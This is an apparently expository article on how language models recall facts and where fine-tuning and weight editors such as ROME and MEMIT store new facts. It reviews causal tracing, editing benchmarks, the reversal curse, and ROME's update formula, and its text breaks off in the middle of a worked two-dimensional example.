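# Where fine-tuning and weight editing store new facts: entity representations or prompt-specific pathways

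## How does a language model recall a fact about an entity?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. The facts it can state come from its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. When a fact goes out of date, developers can train the model further on text that contains the new fact (fine-tuning) or directly calculate a change to a few of its weight matrices (weight editing). Either method can make the model complete a chosen sentence with the new fact, but it is less clear what the weights then store. The fact may be part of what the model computes whenever the entity's name appears, or it may come up only in prompts that resemble the training text. Telling these apart requires understanding how a model recalls facts from its original training.

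### From text to the next token

*Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates editing with the prompt "Slovenia belongs to the continent of", which an unedited model continues with "Europe". The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). Common words are usually single tokens, but many names are split into several, so "Slovenia" becomes "Sloven" and "ia".

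Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. At every token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer makes two additions. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the update is

$$h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + a + m$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the vector at one position as it enters a layer, $h_{\text{out}}$ is the vector at that position as it leaves, $a$ is what attention adds there and $m$ is what the feed-forward layer adds.

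Attention moves information between positions through many heads working in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current token and the tokens before it, then adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the current token's vector. Because heads cannot use later tokens, the vector at "Sloven" is unaffected by the "ia" that follows.

The feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) processes one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a first matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers often describe the second matrix as a memory, where the vector entering it acts as a key and the vector coming out is the value stored under that key. A key that partly matches several stored keys retrieves a blend of their values.

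After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. So for the model to produce "Europe", information about both Slovenia and continents must influence the vector at "of", and information from earlier words can reach that vector only through attention.

### Enrichment, relation, extraction

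Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the most influential description of how a language model recalls a fact, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 (the 48-layer version, with 1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion weights) on about 1,200 prompts per model from CounterFact, a dataset of short factual sentences that stop just before the answer. They kept only prompts the model completed correctly. Each prompt names a subject ("Slovenia") and a relation ("belongs to the continent of"), and the answer is an attribute of the subject ("Europe").

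In their account, recall has three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues call this enrichment.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at that last token extract the one attribute that fits the relation from the enriched subject vector.

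The evidence for the order of events comes from attention knockout. Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in a window of adjacent layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J) and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. It fell by up to 60% when they blocked the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. These models depend heavily on the first token in the text, which in many prompts belongs to the subject. When the first position was exempt from blocking, the largest drop for the subject shrank to about 40%, but the largest drops for the subject and the relation still occurred in the same layers as before.

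To see what the subject vector contains, the same researchers took the vector at the subject's last token in an upper layer (layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2, layer 22 of 28 in GPT-J) and converted it into vocabulary scores, as the model does with its final vector. For Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". They then measured the share of the top 50 tokens that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This "attributes rate" rose through the layers to nearly 50% at the subject's last token, well above the other positions they checked. It was far lower for the token vectors before any layer had acted on them, averaging 19.3% in GPT-2 even for the best token in each subject. When the researchers zeroed the feed-forward updates at the subject's last token for ten consecutive early layers, the rate fell by about 88%, while zeroing the attention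 updates reduced it by less than 30%.

In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update at the last position extracted the answer, meaning that the eventual answer was the update's top-scoring token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward updates at the same position. The answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject vector from which the heads extracted it, so attention was not just copying the most prominent token. In about 30% of these extractions, Geva and colleagues could find a head whose weights link one of the subject's tokens to the answer, so part of the factual knowledge seems to be stored in attention rather than in the feed-forward layers.

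This evidence doesn't yet prove that recall depends on enrichment, because later layers might never use the associations that build up in the subject vector. Geva and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another layer or another run and measures the effect. They took the vectors at the subject's positions from an early layer, before much enrichment had happened, and fed them to attention in all the later layers. The extraction rate dropped by up to 50%. Doing the same at the other positions had a weaker effect, which suggests that their vectors are ready for use almost from the start. At every position, though, much of the preparation happens in the first layer. For the non-subject tokens, extraction rose from 5% of prompts when attention received raw token vectors to 59% when it received the first layer's output.

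A drop of half is strong evidence that enrichment matters, but much of the extraction remains, so the account describes the main route in these models, not the only one. Both the attributes rate and the extraction rate depend on converting intermediate vectors into vocabulary scores, which Geva and colleagues acknowledge is only an approximation, especially in early layers. The knockout results do not depend on that conversion, and I would put more weight on them if the question were only where information flows.

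### Why a name's information collects at its last token

Enrichment happens at the subject's last token because each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson et al., 2024) illustrates this with the Space Needle, the tower in Seattle. At "Space", the model has no basis for adding anything about Seattle, because the text could continue as "Space Jam" or "Space Station". The whole name is available only at the end of "Needle". Similarly, "Sloven" could begin either "Slovenia" or "Slovenian". There are exceptions, since a fragment such as "The Eiff" may be enough to identify the Eiffel Tower.

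Geva and colleagues tested this directly by blocking the last position of the prompt from attending to all but one of the subject's tokens. The model's prediction usually stayed the same if the remaining token was the subject's last, but the probability of the answer typically fell by 50–100% if it was an earlier one.

Feucht and colleagues found a further sign of enrichment in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the token at a given position or a nearby one from the hidden state. At most positions the probes could still do this after several layers. At the last token of a CounterFact subject, their accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for the preceding tokens and for the current token itself. The same happened with multi-token words such as "northeastern". Feucht and colleagues interpret this erasure as a result of the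 model overwriting the fragments with a representation of the whole. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the enrichment account well, since in that account the vector at "ia" mostly represents the country after a few layers, and no longer the token itself.

### What newer models add

GPT-2 and GPT-J are old and small by current standards. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied the same question in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each. They froze the vectors at the entity's tokens after a given layer, so that every higher layer received the same version, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.61 of 32 in LLaMA and 7.97 of 36 in Qwen. When they instead swapped in another entity's vectors in the layers above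 that point, the model stopped giving the right answer in more than 94% of cases. Enrichment therefore also occurs in these newer models and finishes in the early layers.

Recall is spread across several layers. Hochman and colleagues searched for the smallest set of layers that the entity's vectors had to pass through, and the average set contained about six layers in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding. For roughly 80% of prompts, they also found a second set, generally longer and deeper, that produced the same answer. They caution that a model may never use these backup paths in an ordinary run. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that a fact is stored in a single layer, where an editor could simply find and overwrite it.

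The relative importance of attention and feed-forward layers also varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and found the familiar reliance on early feed-forward layers in most GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models, early attention at the subject's last token seemed to matter more, but their tests gave mixed evidence for this. Restoring clean attention outputs in a corrupted run helped Qwen a great deal, and zeroing early attention clearly impaired recall. However, severing the most influential attention layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B removed only about 8% of the effect, against 84% for the feed-forward equivalent. Findings are more consistent about where recall happens than about which component is responsible. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) likewise reports that two sites are active in every language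 model it covers, one in early layers at the entity's tokens and the other in middle-to-late layers at the last token of the prompt.

That later site, the prompt's last position, may do more than extract the fact. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied facts that change over time, with prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". In four models of 7 to 8 billion weights, they transplanted the vector at the subject's last token from a run with one year into a run with another. This raised the score of the first year's answer and lowered the score of the second's, so the enriched subject vector already reflected the year. They also found a parallel route, in which the last position attends directly to the year and upper feed-forward layers there turn it into a preference for one answer. Most prompts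 used both routes, and their contributions added up. The study covers only English prompts that open with the year, and the second route shows how the year affects the answer rather than where the model stores the fact. Still, feed-forward layers at the last position help choose between facts, and training on a new fact could change the model's answer through the same layers.

### Two destinations for a new fact

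Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on new text. For each token, the procedure measures how low a probability the model assigned to it and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. This objective doesn't specify a layer or a token position, so any change that makes the text more likely satisfies it. A weight editor instead starts with a fact expressed as a triple of subject, relation and object, replaces the object, and calculates new weights for selected matrices. ROME, a widely used editor, changes the second matrix of one feed-forward layer so that the key produced at the subject's last token retrieves a new value.

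*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) names two ways a fine-tuned model can retrieve a new fact, and the names also apply to edited models. In the **enrichment pathway**, the model adds the fact to the residual stream while it processes the entity's tokens. In the **recall pathway**, it looks the fact up at the last token of the prompt, just before it generates the answer. Nief and colleagues found that fine-tuned models use both, in proportions that depend on the model and the sentence. The recall pathway can be confused with Geva's third step, extraction, which also takes place at the last token. In extraction, attention retrieves something already in the subject's vector, whereas in the recall pathway, weights acting at the last token supply the new fact, so the vector need not contain it.

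Yan and colleagues use the example of an edit that makes a model complete "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" with "Antarctica". Before the edit, early layers add European associations at "ia", the last token of "Slovenia". Attention also brings the idea of a continent to "of", where attention heads extract "Europe".

If the change works through the enrichment pathway, the vector entering an altered feed-forward layer at "ia" matches the key for the edit, and the layer adds a component that favours "Antarctica". That component stays in the residual stream at "ia". The upper layers work as before. The relation reaches "of", and attention heads extract a continent from "ia". The old association may remain, since other layers may still contribute "Europe", and the new component has to outweigh them.

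Now suppose the change works through the recall pathway. The vector at "ia" is unchanged and still points to Europe. Attention carries information about Slovenia and about continents to the last token, "of". In the later layers, altered weights then respond to the particular combination of numbers that this prompt produces there, and they push the output towards "Antarctica". The change affects another prompt that mentions Slovenia only if that prompt produces a similar combination at its own last token.

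The two models output the same word for the edited sentence, so distinguishing them requires examining the hidden state at "ia". If that state encodes the new continent whatever text surrounds the name, the fact has entity-attached storage. A model that relies only on the recall pathway encodes nothing about Antarctica at that position.

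## Which questions fail after a fact is inserted, and what does each storage route predict?

Most studies of edited models insert a fact, ask related questions and count the right answers, without examining hidden states. Those scores are evidence about storage only on questions where the enrichment and recall pathways would lead to different answers, so it helps to derive each pathway's predictions before looking at the results.

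### What each pathway predicts

Suppose, as before, that an edit makes a model complete "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" with "Antarctica".

A paraphrase query keeps the name but rewords the rest, as in "Slovenia lies on the continent of". The vector at "ia" doesn't depend on the text after the name, so a change that works through the enrichment pathway takes full effect in any prompt that opens with "Slovenia". Text before the name, as in "On which continent is Slovenia?", can shift that vector somewhat. A change that works through the recall pathway should weaken as the prompt departs from the training sentence, because the vector at the prompt's last token depends on all of the wording.

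An alias query uses a different name for the entity, as in "The Republic of Slovenia belongs to the continent of". The enrichment pathway supplies the new continent only if the early layers give the alias nearly the same key as the original name, which can be checked with whitened similarity. The recall pathway may handle an alias better because it acts later, after the model has had more layers to identify the country, and because the rest of the prompt is unchanged. An edit stored at the entity's name can fail an alias query because it responds to only one form of the name, so a failure does not by itself show that storage is prompt-specific.

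Other questions test whether the edit has spread. "The capital of Slovenia is" should still produce "Ljubljana", and "Croatia belongs to the continent of" should still produce "Europe". If the edit works through enrichment, the subject vector contains the Antarctic component whatever the question, so the edit may also change answers about Slovenia's other attributes. If it works through recall, the altered weights respond to the state at the end of the prompt, so the edit may also change the answer when another country replaces Slovenia in the same sentence.

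Consequence queries combine the new fact with facts the model already has. Some require a further fact about the new object. For example, "The highest mountain on the continent that Slovenia belongs to is" should now produce "Mount Vinson", so the model has to retrieve Antarctica and then its highest mountain. Enrichment makes this possible because the new continent enters the residual stream early enough for later layers to do the second lookup. Recall produces "Antarctica" just before the output, too late for another lookup, and this prompt doesn't end like the edited sentence in any case.

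In other consequence queries, the edited entity is the bridge entity. For example, "The country whose capital is Ljubljana belongs to the continent of" never names Slovenia. An enrichment edit can act only if the model identifies Slovenia at some token in the prompt before the edited layer, so it fails if the model does this only in its late layers. Recall could still succeed because it only needs Slovenia and continents to be combined at the last token.

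A reversal query gives the object, and the model must supply the subject. Each continent contains many countries, so a capital makes a better example here. Suppose an edit makes Maribor the capital of Slovenia. The reversal query is "Maribor is the capital of". An enrichment edit changes what the model computes at "Slovenia", and a recall edit changes what it computes at the end of a prompt about Slovenia's capital. Neither change should affect a prompt that starts from Maribor.

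| Query | Example and correct answer after the edit | Enrichment pathway | Recall pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Slovenia lies on the continent of" (Antarctica) | Succeeds | Weakens as the wording departs from the training text |
| Alias | "The Republic of Slovenia belongs to the continent of" (Antarctica) | Succeeds only if the alias produces a similar key | Can succeed once the model has identified the country |
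| Other relation of the same subject | "The capital of Slovenia is" (Ljubljana) | At risk from the new component | Mostly safe |
| Same relation, neighbouring subject | "Croatia belongs to the continent of" (Europe) | Safe unless the two keys are similar | At risk, since the prompt ends the same way |
| Onward composition | "The highest mountain on the continent that Slovenia belongs to is" (Mount Vinson) | Can succeed | Fails |
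| Edited entity as bridge | "The country whose capital is Ljubljana belongs to the continent of" (Antarctica) | Fails if the model works out "Slovenia" too late | Can succeed if the final state resembles the edited prompt's |
| Reversal | After "The capital of Slovenia is Maribor": "Maribor is the capital of" (Slovenia) | Fails | Fails |

Onward composition questions distinguish the two pathways best, because the model can answer them only if the fact is available before the last layers. Damage to other answers also helps distinguish them, depending on whether it affects questions about the same subject or questions with similar wording. Reversal failures are consistent with both pathways. A failed bridge query isn't evidence against either, since an enrichment edit can easily miss it and success through recall is far from guaranteed.

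### Six tests on one model

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, ran most of these tests on GPT-J with ROME and other editors, including MEMIT, MEND, FT-L and IKE. MEMIT spreads ROME's kind of change over several layers. MEND uses a separately trained network to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a weight change. FT-L is plain fine-tuning of one feed-forward matrix. IKE leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt, along with worked examples.

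T-Patcher, the most useful comparison, adds a few neurons to the feed-forward block of the model's last layer and trains them at the positions where the model generates the answer. No attention follows that layer, so nothing computed there at the subject's name can reach the answer. T-Patcher can therefore only edit the recall pathway, while ROME and MEMIT make their edits at the subject's last token.

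| Test on GPT-J (% correct or preserved) | ROME | MEMIT | MEND | T-Patcher | FT-L | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 86.63 | 73.13 | 74.20 | 83.98 | 97.53 | 72.67 |
| Alias | 37.42 | 27.73 | 42.45 | 96.65 | 72.96 | 88.77 |
| Other relations of the subject | 78.94 | 86.78 | 73.50 | 91.51 | 12.88 | 84.13 |
| Neighbouring subjects | 93.61 | 97.17 | 93.75 | 8.37 | 1.02 | 35.57 |
| Onward composition | 50.91 | 52.74 | 11.34 | 3.10 | 1.34 | 55.38 |
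| Reversal | 46.42 | 47.67 | 0.00 | 33.62 | 8.05 | 92.96 |

The paraphrase and neighbour scores come from CounterFact. The alias, onward composition and reversal scores come from Yao and colleagues' extension of ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. In one onward composition example, an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, and the edited model then has to name the city where he lived as a student.

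On onward composition, ROME and MEMIT answered about half the questions correctly, while T-Patcher answered 3.10%. On aliases, T-Patcher scored 96.65% and ROME 37.42%. Both results match the predictions. ROME and T-Patcher scored nearly the same on paraphrases, probably because the rewordings are too mild. Researchers often produce such paraphrases by translating a sentence into another language and back, and Yao and colleagues complain that the results differ from the original by little more than a few words.

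T-Patcher's edits tolerate aliases, but on CounterFact it preserved only 8.37% of answers about neighbouring subjects, so its added neurons seem to respond more to the form of the question than to the entity. FT-L is the extreme case because it also overwrote most of the subject's other attributes, and a model that gives the new answer to almost every question will also give it when asked about an alias. An alias score therefore means little without a measure of how the same edit affects neighbouring subjects.

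This evidence is only suggestive because the comparison is not controlled. T-Patcher and ROME differ in more than where they make the change, and MEND fits neither profile, with middling alias scores and poor onward composition. The neighbour and alias scores also come from different datasets. Yao and colleagues give no scores for the unedited model on the alias, onward and reversal questions, so it is unclear how many answers the edits produced.

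### Two benchmarks that disagree about aliases

The alias result is also in dispute. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests what else should change, or stay the same, after an edit. It draws on Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and covers 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular entities, with roughly 19 to 27 questions per edit. In its Subject Aliasing test, an edit to the siblings of the musician Prince should also hold when a question calls him "Prince Roger Nelson". Accuracy was at least 86.8% for every editor and model tested, including ROME on GPT-J, which scored 37.42% in Yao and colleagues' evaluation.

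Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so an alias counted only if the model already connected it with the attribute. They also accepted an answer if it appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens. Yao and colleagues did not filter their 293 ZsRE alias questions in this way. They took aliases from Wikidata or, if it had none, asked GPT-4 for synonyms, and some of the questions change more than the name. "When was Liu Song dynasty abolished?" became "When was the end of the Former Song dynasty?", and a question about table tennis became one about "ping pang".

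Both results are compatible with storage at the name. If a model's early layers already represent two names as the same entity, the names should produce similar keys and the edit should carry over. An alias the model has barely learned should produce a different key, so the edit would not reach it. Neither benchmark measured the keys, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

RippleEdits reports much worse results for editors on the subject's other attributes. Its Relation Specificity test checks, for example, whether the model still names Prince's mother correctly after the edit to his siblings. On GPT-2, averaged over the three groups of facts, ROME scored 37.6, MEMIT 39.1 and MEND 34.4. Since the model had answered all of these questions correctly beforehand, the edits damaged well over half of the facts tested. Yao and colleagues found far less damage in GPT-J, using a different measure.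 The enrichment pathway predicts damage to other facts about the subject, but MEND, which does not specifically target the subject's last token, does about as badly as ROME.

### Questions that chain facts together

RippleEdits has separate tests for the two kinds of composition. Compositionality I continues onward from the new object, as in a question about the profession of Prince's sibling. In Compositionality II the edited entity is the bridge: the question is about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, and the model has to work out that this is Prince. The averages on GPT-2 were:

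| RippleEdits test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onward from the new object (Compositionality I) | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Edited entity as bridge (Compositionality II) | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |

ROME does equally well on both, which is surprising if it writes only at the entity's name. However, in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a large difference in GPT-J when they split two-step questions by which step contained the edited fact. With ROME applied at layer 5, the model answered 28.3% correctly when the edited fact came first and 3.9% when it came second, where the edited entity is the bridge between the two steps.

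Missing knowledge doesn't explain the low figure. In the bridge group, the edited model correctly answered 79.7% of direct questions about the new fact and 74.9% of direct questions about the other step. If those successes were independent, it would have answered both questions correctly in about 60% of cases.

Several differences could explain the disagreement. Cohen and colleagues accepted the target anywhere in 20 tokens and removed questions the model could not answer before the edit, whereas He and colleagues prompted the model to answer directly. The depth of the edit may also matter. ROME usually edits layer 17 of 48 in the GPT-2 model and layer 5 of 28 in GPT-J, so the GPT-2 model has more layers in which to identify a bridge entity before it reaches the edit. When He and colleagues moved the edit to layer 20, the model scored higher on bridge questions than on onward ones, though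 both scores were low.

The best-known benchmark for chained facts doesn't separate these cases. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) drew chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, kept only those whose individual facts GPT-J could recall, and changed one or more links. In one chain, the creator of WALL-E becomes James Watt, and the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, move to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The researchers wrote three versions of each question and counted a chain as correct if the model got any of them right.

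GPT-J answered 40.5% of the chains before editing. After ROME, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts individually but answered only 7.4% of the chains. After MEMIT, it recalled 96.2% of the facts and answered 7.0% of the chains. Recall of an edited fact is therefore a poor guide to whether the model can answer questions that depend on it. The low chain scores don't establish which route stored the facts, because an edited fact can fall anywhere in a chain and an enrichment edit is expected to miss many bridge entities.

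Zhong and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning before answering. The unedited model did not improve (39.5%), but the score after ROME rose to 19.9%. Once the model has written the name of the intermediate entity, that name is in the text and an edit attached to it can take effect. Writing out the reasoning also turns part of a long question into a short sentence like the one used for the edit, which would help the recall pathway too.

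The kind of wrong answer is more revealing. If an edit relies on the recall pathway and a new prompt does not trigger it, the model should give the old answer. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failures after ROME in each of three models. The model gave the old answer in only 27% of cases in GPT-2, 24% in GPT-NeoX and 20.5% in LLaMA. In the rest, it avoided answering or produced a wrong object or unrelated text. So ROME's edits usually affect the output on these prompts without producing the correct answer. This is consistent with the edit adding a strong new component to the subject's vector, although general damage to the edited matrix could have a similar effect. The classification also does not distinguish between types of question.

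The models can often use a new fact when it is in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues tried starting the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. Across the three groups of facts, this beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. At least part of the difficulty therefore comes from how the weights make the fact available, not from the reasoning the questions require.

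### What a newer benchmark adds

*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines these question types in a much larger benchmark of about 311,000 edits from 25 domains. Each edit comes with one question whose answer should change and one whose answer should not. The first may be a paraphrase, an alias query, a reversal, a chain or a mixture of several. For example, a question about which genetic variant is on the same chromosome as another gene combines an alias, a reversal and a chain.

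After editing with ROME, LLaMA 3.1 8B reproduced 75.81% of the edits but scored 51.38% on the questions whose answers should change, compared with 51.81% before editing. AlphaEdit, a later method in ROME's family that restricts the update to protect existing knowledge, reached 55.10%. Fine-tuning a single layer reached 69.00%, and IKE, which puts the fact in the prompt, reached 89.52%. ROME had more effect on GPT-J, where it raised the score from 33.04% to 45.33%.

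The unedited model scores so high because Chen and colleagues count a token as correct if it is among the model's five most likely predictions. Without the unedited model's score for comparison, 51.38% would look like partial success. Where the model lacked one of the other facts in a chain, the researchers temporarily edited that in as well, so missing background knowledge does not explain the failures. In one example with GPT-2, the edit places a nebula in the constellation Cepheus, and the question is which constellation borders the nebula's own. The model gave the correct answer, Cygnus, only with IKE.

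These results extend the older findings to a newer model, but they don't show which storage route its edits use. The overall score mixes onward composition with reversals, which should fail under both routes. Fine-tuning's advantage over ROME is also hard to interpret, because a top-five criterion favors any method that makes the new object more likely in many contexts.

### A fact reachable from one entity only

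Reversal failures also occur in ordinary training, where no editor chooses a layer or a token. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they fine-tuned models on invented celebrities, some always introduced by name, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always by description. A model trained on the sentence about Barrington can complete it from her name but cannot name her when given the film.

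The direction of training offers a partial explanation, and *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes the failure in part to the training objective. When the model reads the Barrington sentence, it learns to predict the title from the name but never has to predict the name from the title, because the title comes later. The fact becomes reachable from Barrington, whether at the tokens of her name or at the last token of a prompt about her, but not from the title. A fact can therefore have entity-attached storage at one entity and none at the other.

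The results for edited models are less extreme. ROME scored 46.42% on Yao and colleagues' reversal questions and MEND scored zero. IKE reached 92.96%, as expected, because it puts the new fact in the prompt, where the model can read it in either direction. On GPT-2, ROME scored 26.5 and MEND 39.1 on Logical Generalization, a RippleEdits test that includes symmetric relations, such as siblings, along with other inferences. The two benchmarks rank ROME and MEND in opposite orders, so neither score cleanly measures reversal.

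Some of the questions are also doubtful. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that exchanging A and B does not always produce a valid inverse. One of Yao and colleagues' edits makes Babur the father of Nebaioth, and the reversed question is who Babur's son is. The historical Babur had several sons, so a model that names one of them is not wrong. Chen and colleagues ask for a language that follows the procedural programming paradigm and expect "PL/Lua", one of many correct answers.

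Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the curse persists under ordinary training even with trillions of tokens, and they link this to Zipf's law, the tendency for most items in a large body of text to be rare. They trained models on every text twice, once in the normal order and once reversed with chosen segments, such as names, kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks, because the model had to predict each entity from the other.

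## What do ROME and MEMIT write at the subject's last token?

ROME and MEMIT calculate their weight changes from explicit formulas, which specify the layer, the token position and the vector that the edited layer should produce. We can therefore study where a fact is stored more directly than by scoring answers to test questions. The choice of the subject's last token came from an experiment called causal tracing.

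### Causal tracing

Meng and his co-workers designed causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find out which hidden states matter when a model recalls a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". The method runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record every hidden state.
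2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model loses much of its information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, the noise remains, but they replace the hidden state at one token and one layer with its value from the clean run. The later layers then run as usual.

The indirect effect of that hidden state is the increase in the probability of the correct answer from the second run to the third. A large increase means the state carries information the model can use to recall the fact.

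Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, already completed correctly. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring only the layer-15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 percentage points. Restoring late-layer states at the prompt's last token also had strong effects, as expected, because the model predicts the next token from that position.

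To compare feed-forward and attention layers, the researchers restored the outputs of each kind alone. Restoring a single output made almost no difference, so they restored those of ten adjacent layers together. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. The researchers also restored an early hidden state at that token while holding the token's feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. The early state then lost its effect, so it seems to matter mainly through the feed-forward layers that process it next.

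Some facts depart from the average pattern. For the fact that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", and restoring states at "Electric" has little effect. The overall pattern was similar in GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX, but early attention at the subject's last token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL.

Meng and colleagues hypothesized from these results that middle feed-forward layers store facts and retrieve them at the subject's last token. This hypothesis is close to the enrichment account in the first section. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, and they built ROME to test this by writing a new fact into a single layer.

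### ROME step by step

ROME changes the second matrix, $W$, of one feed-forward layer (layer 17 in GPT-2 XL, counting from zero). It computes a key vector that identifies the subject and a value vector that produces the new object, then changes $W$ so that it maps the key to the value.

**The key.** ROME runs the model on short random texts that end with the subject, such as "Slovenia". At the subject's last token, "ia", it reads the vector that enters $W$ and averages the results:

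$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $x_j$ is a random prefix and $k(\cdot)$ is the vector entering $W$ at the last token. The ROME paper's main text lists 50 prefixes, but its implementation notes list 20. Averaging over prefixes makes the key depend less on any particular preceding text. Without prefixes, the overall editing score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1. The relation comes after the name, so the key contains no information about continents.

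**The value.** ROME then searches for a vector $z$ that makes the model produce the new object when it replaces the feed-forward output at "ia". The search uses gradient descent with the weights frozen, and it minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P_z\left(o^* \mid x_j + p\right) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\right)$$

In this formula, $P_z$ is the model's output distribution with $z$ in place, $P$ is the original distribution, $o^*$ is the new object ("Antarctica") and $p$ is the edit prompt ("Slovenia belongs to the continent of"). The first term makes the new object likely. The second term penalises changes in how the model continues $p'$, a prompt of the form "Slovenia is a", so that the model still treats Slovenia as a country. The resulting vector is the value, $v_*$.

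**The update.** Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer already uses, and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME assumes that $W$ minimises the squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$, which implies $WKK^T = VK^T$. It then looks for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that keeps this error as small as possible while satisfying $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ exactly. Solving this with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$, gives

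$$\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ and writing $C = KK^T$ leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$, and then using the requirement that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, gives the update:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Nobody knows the true set of stored keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 key vectors that the model produced from Wikipedia text.

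The formula also determines what happens to every other key. For any key $k$,

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is the share of the edit that $k$ receives, and its numerator is the whitened similarity of $k$ and $k_*$. The share is 1 for the original key $k_*$ and 0 for a key with zero whitened similarity to it, so an edit can fail to affect the answer to a question whose wording produces a different key.

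### A worked example in two dimensions

Real keys and values contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that the first number in a value favours "Europe" and the second favours "Antarctica". Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}2\\ 1\end{pmatrix},\quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 4\end{pmatrix}$$

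Before the edit, the key for Slovenia retrieves $Wk_* = (3, 0)$, which favours Europe. The required change is $v_* - Wk_* = (-2, 4)$. Next, $C^{-1}k_* = (0.5, 1)$, and its product with $k_*$ is $0.5 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 2$. So $\Lambda = (-1, 2)$, and

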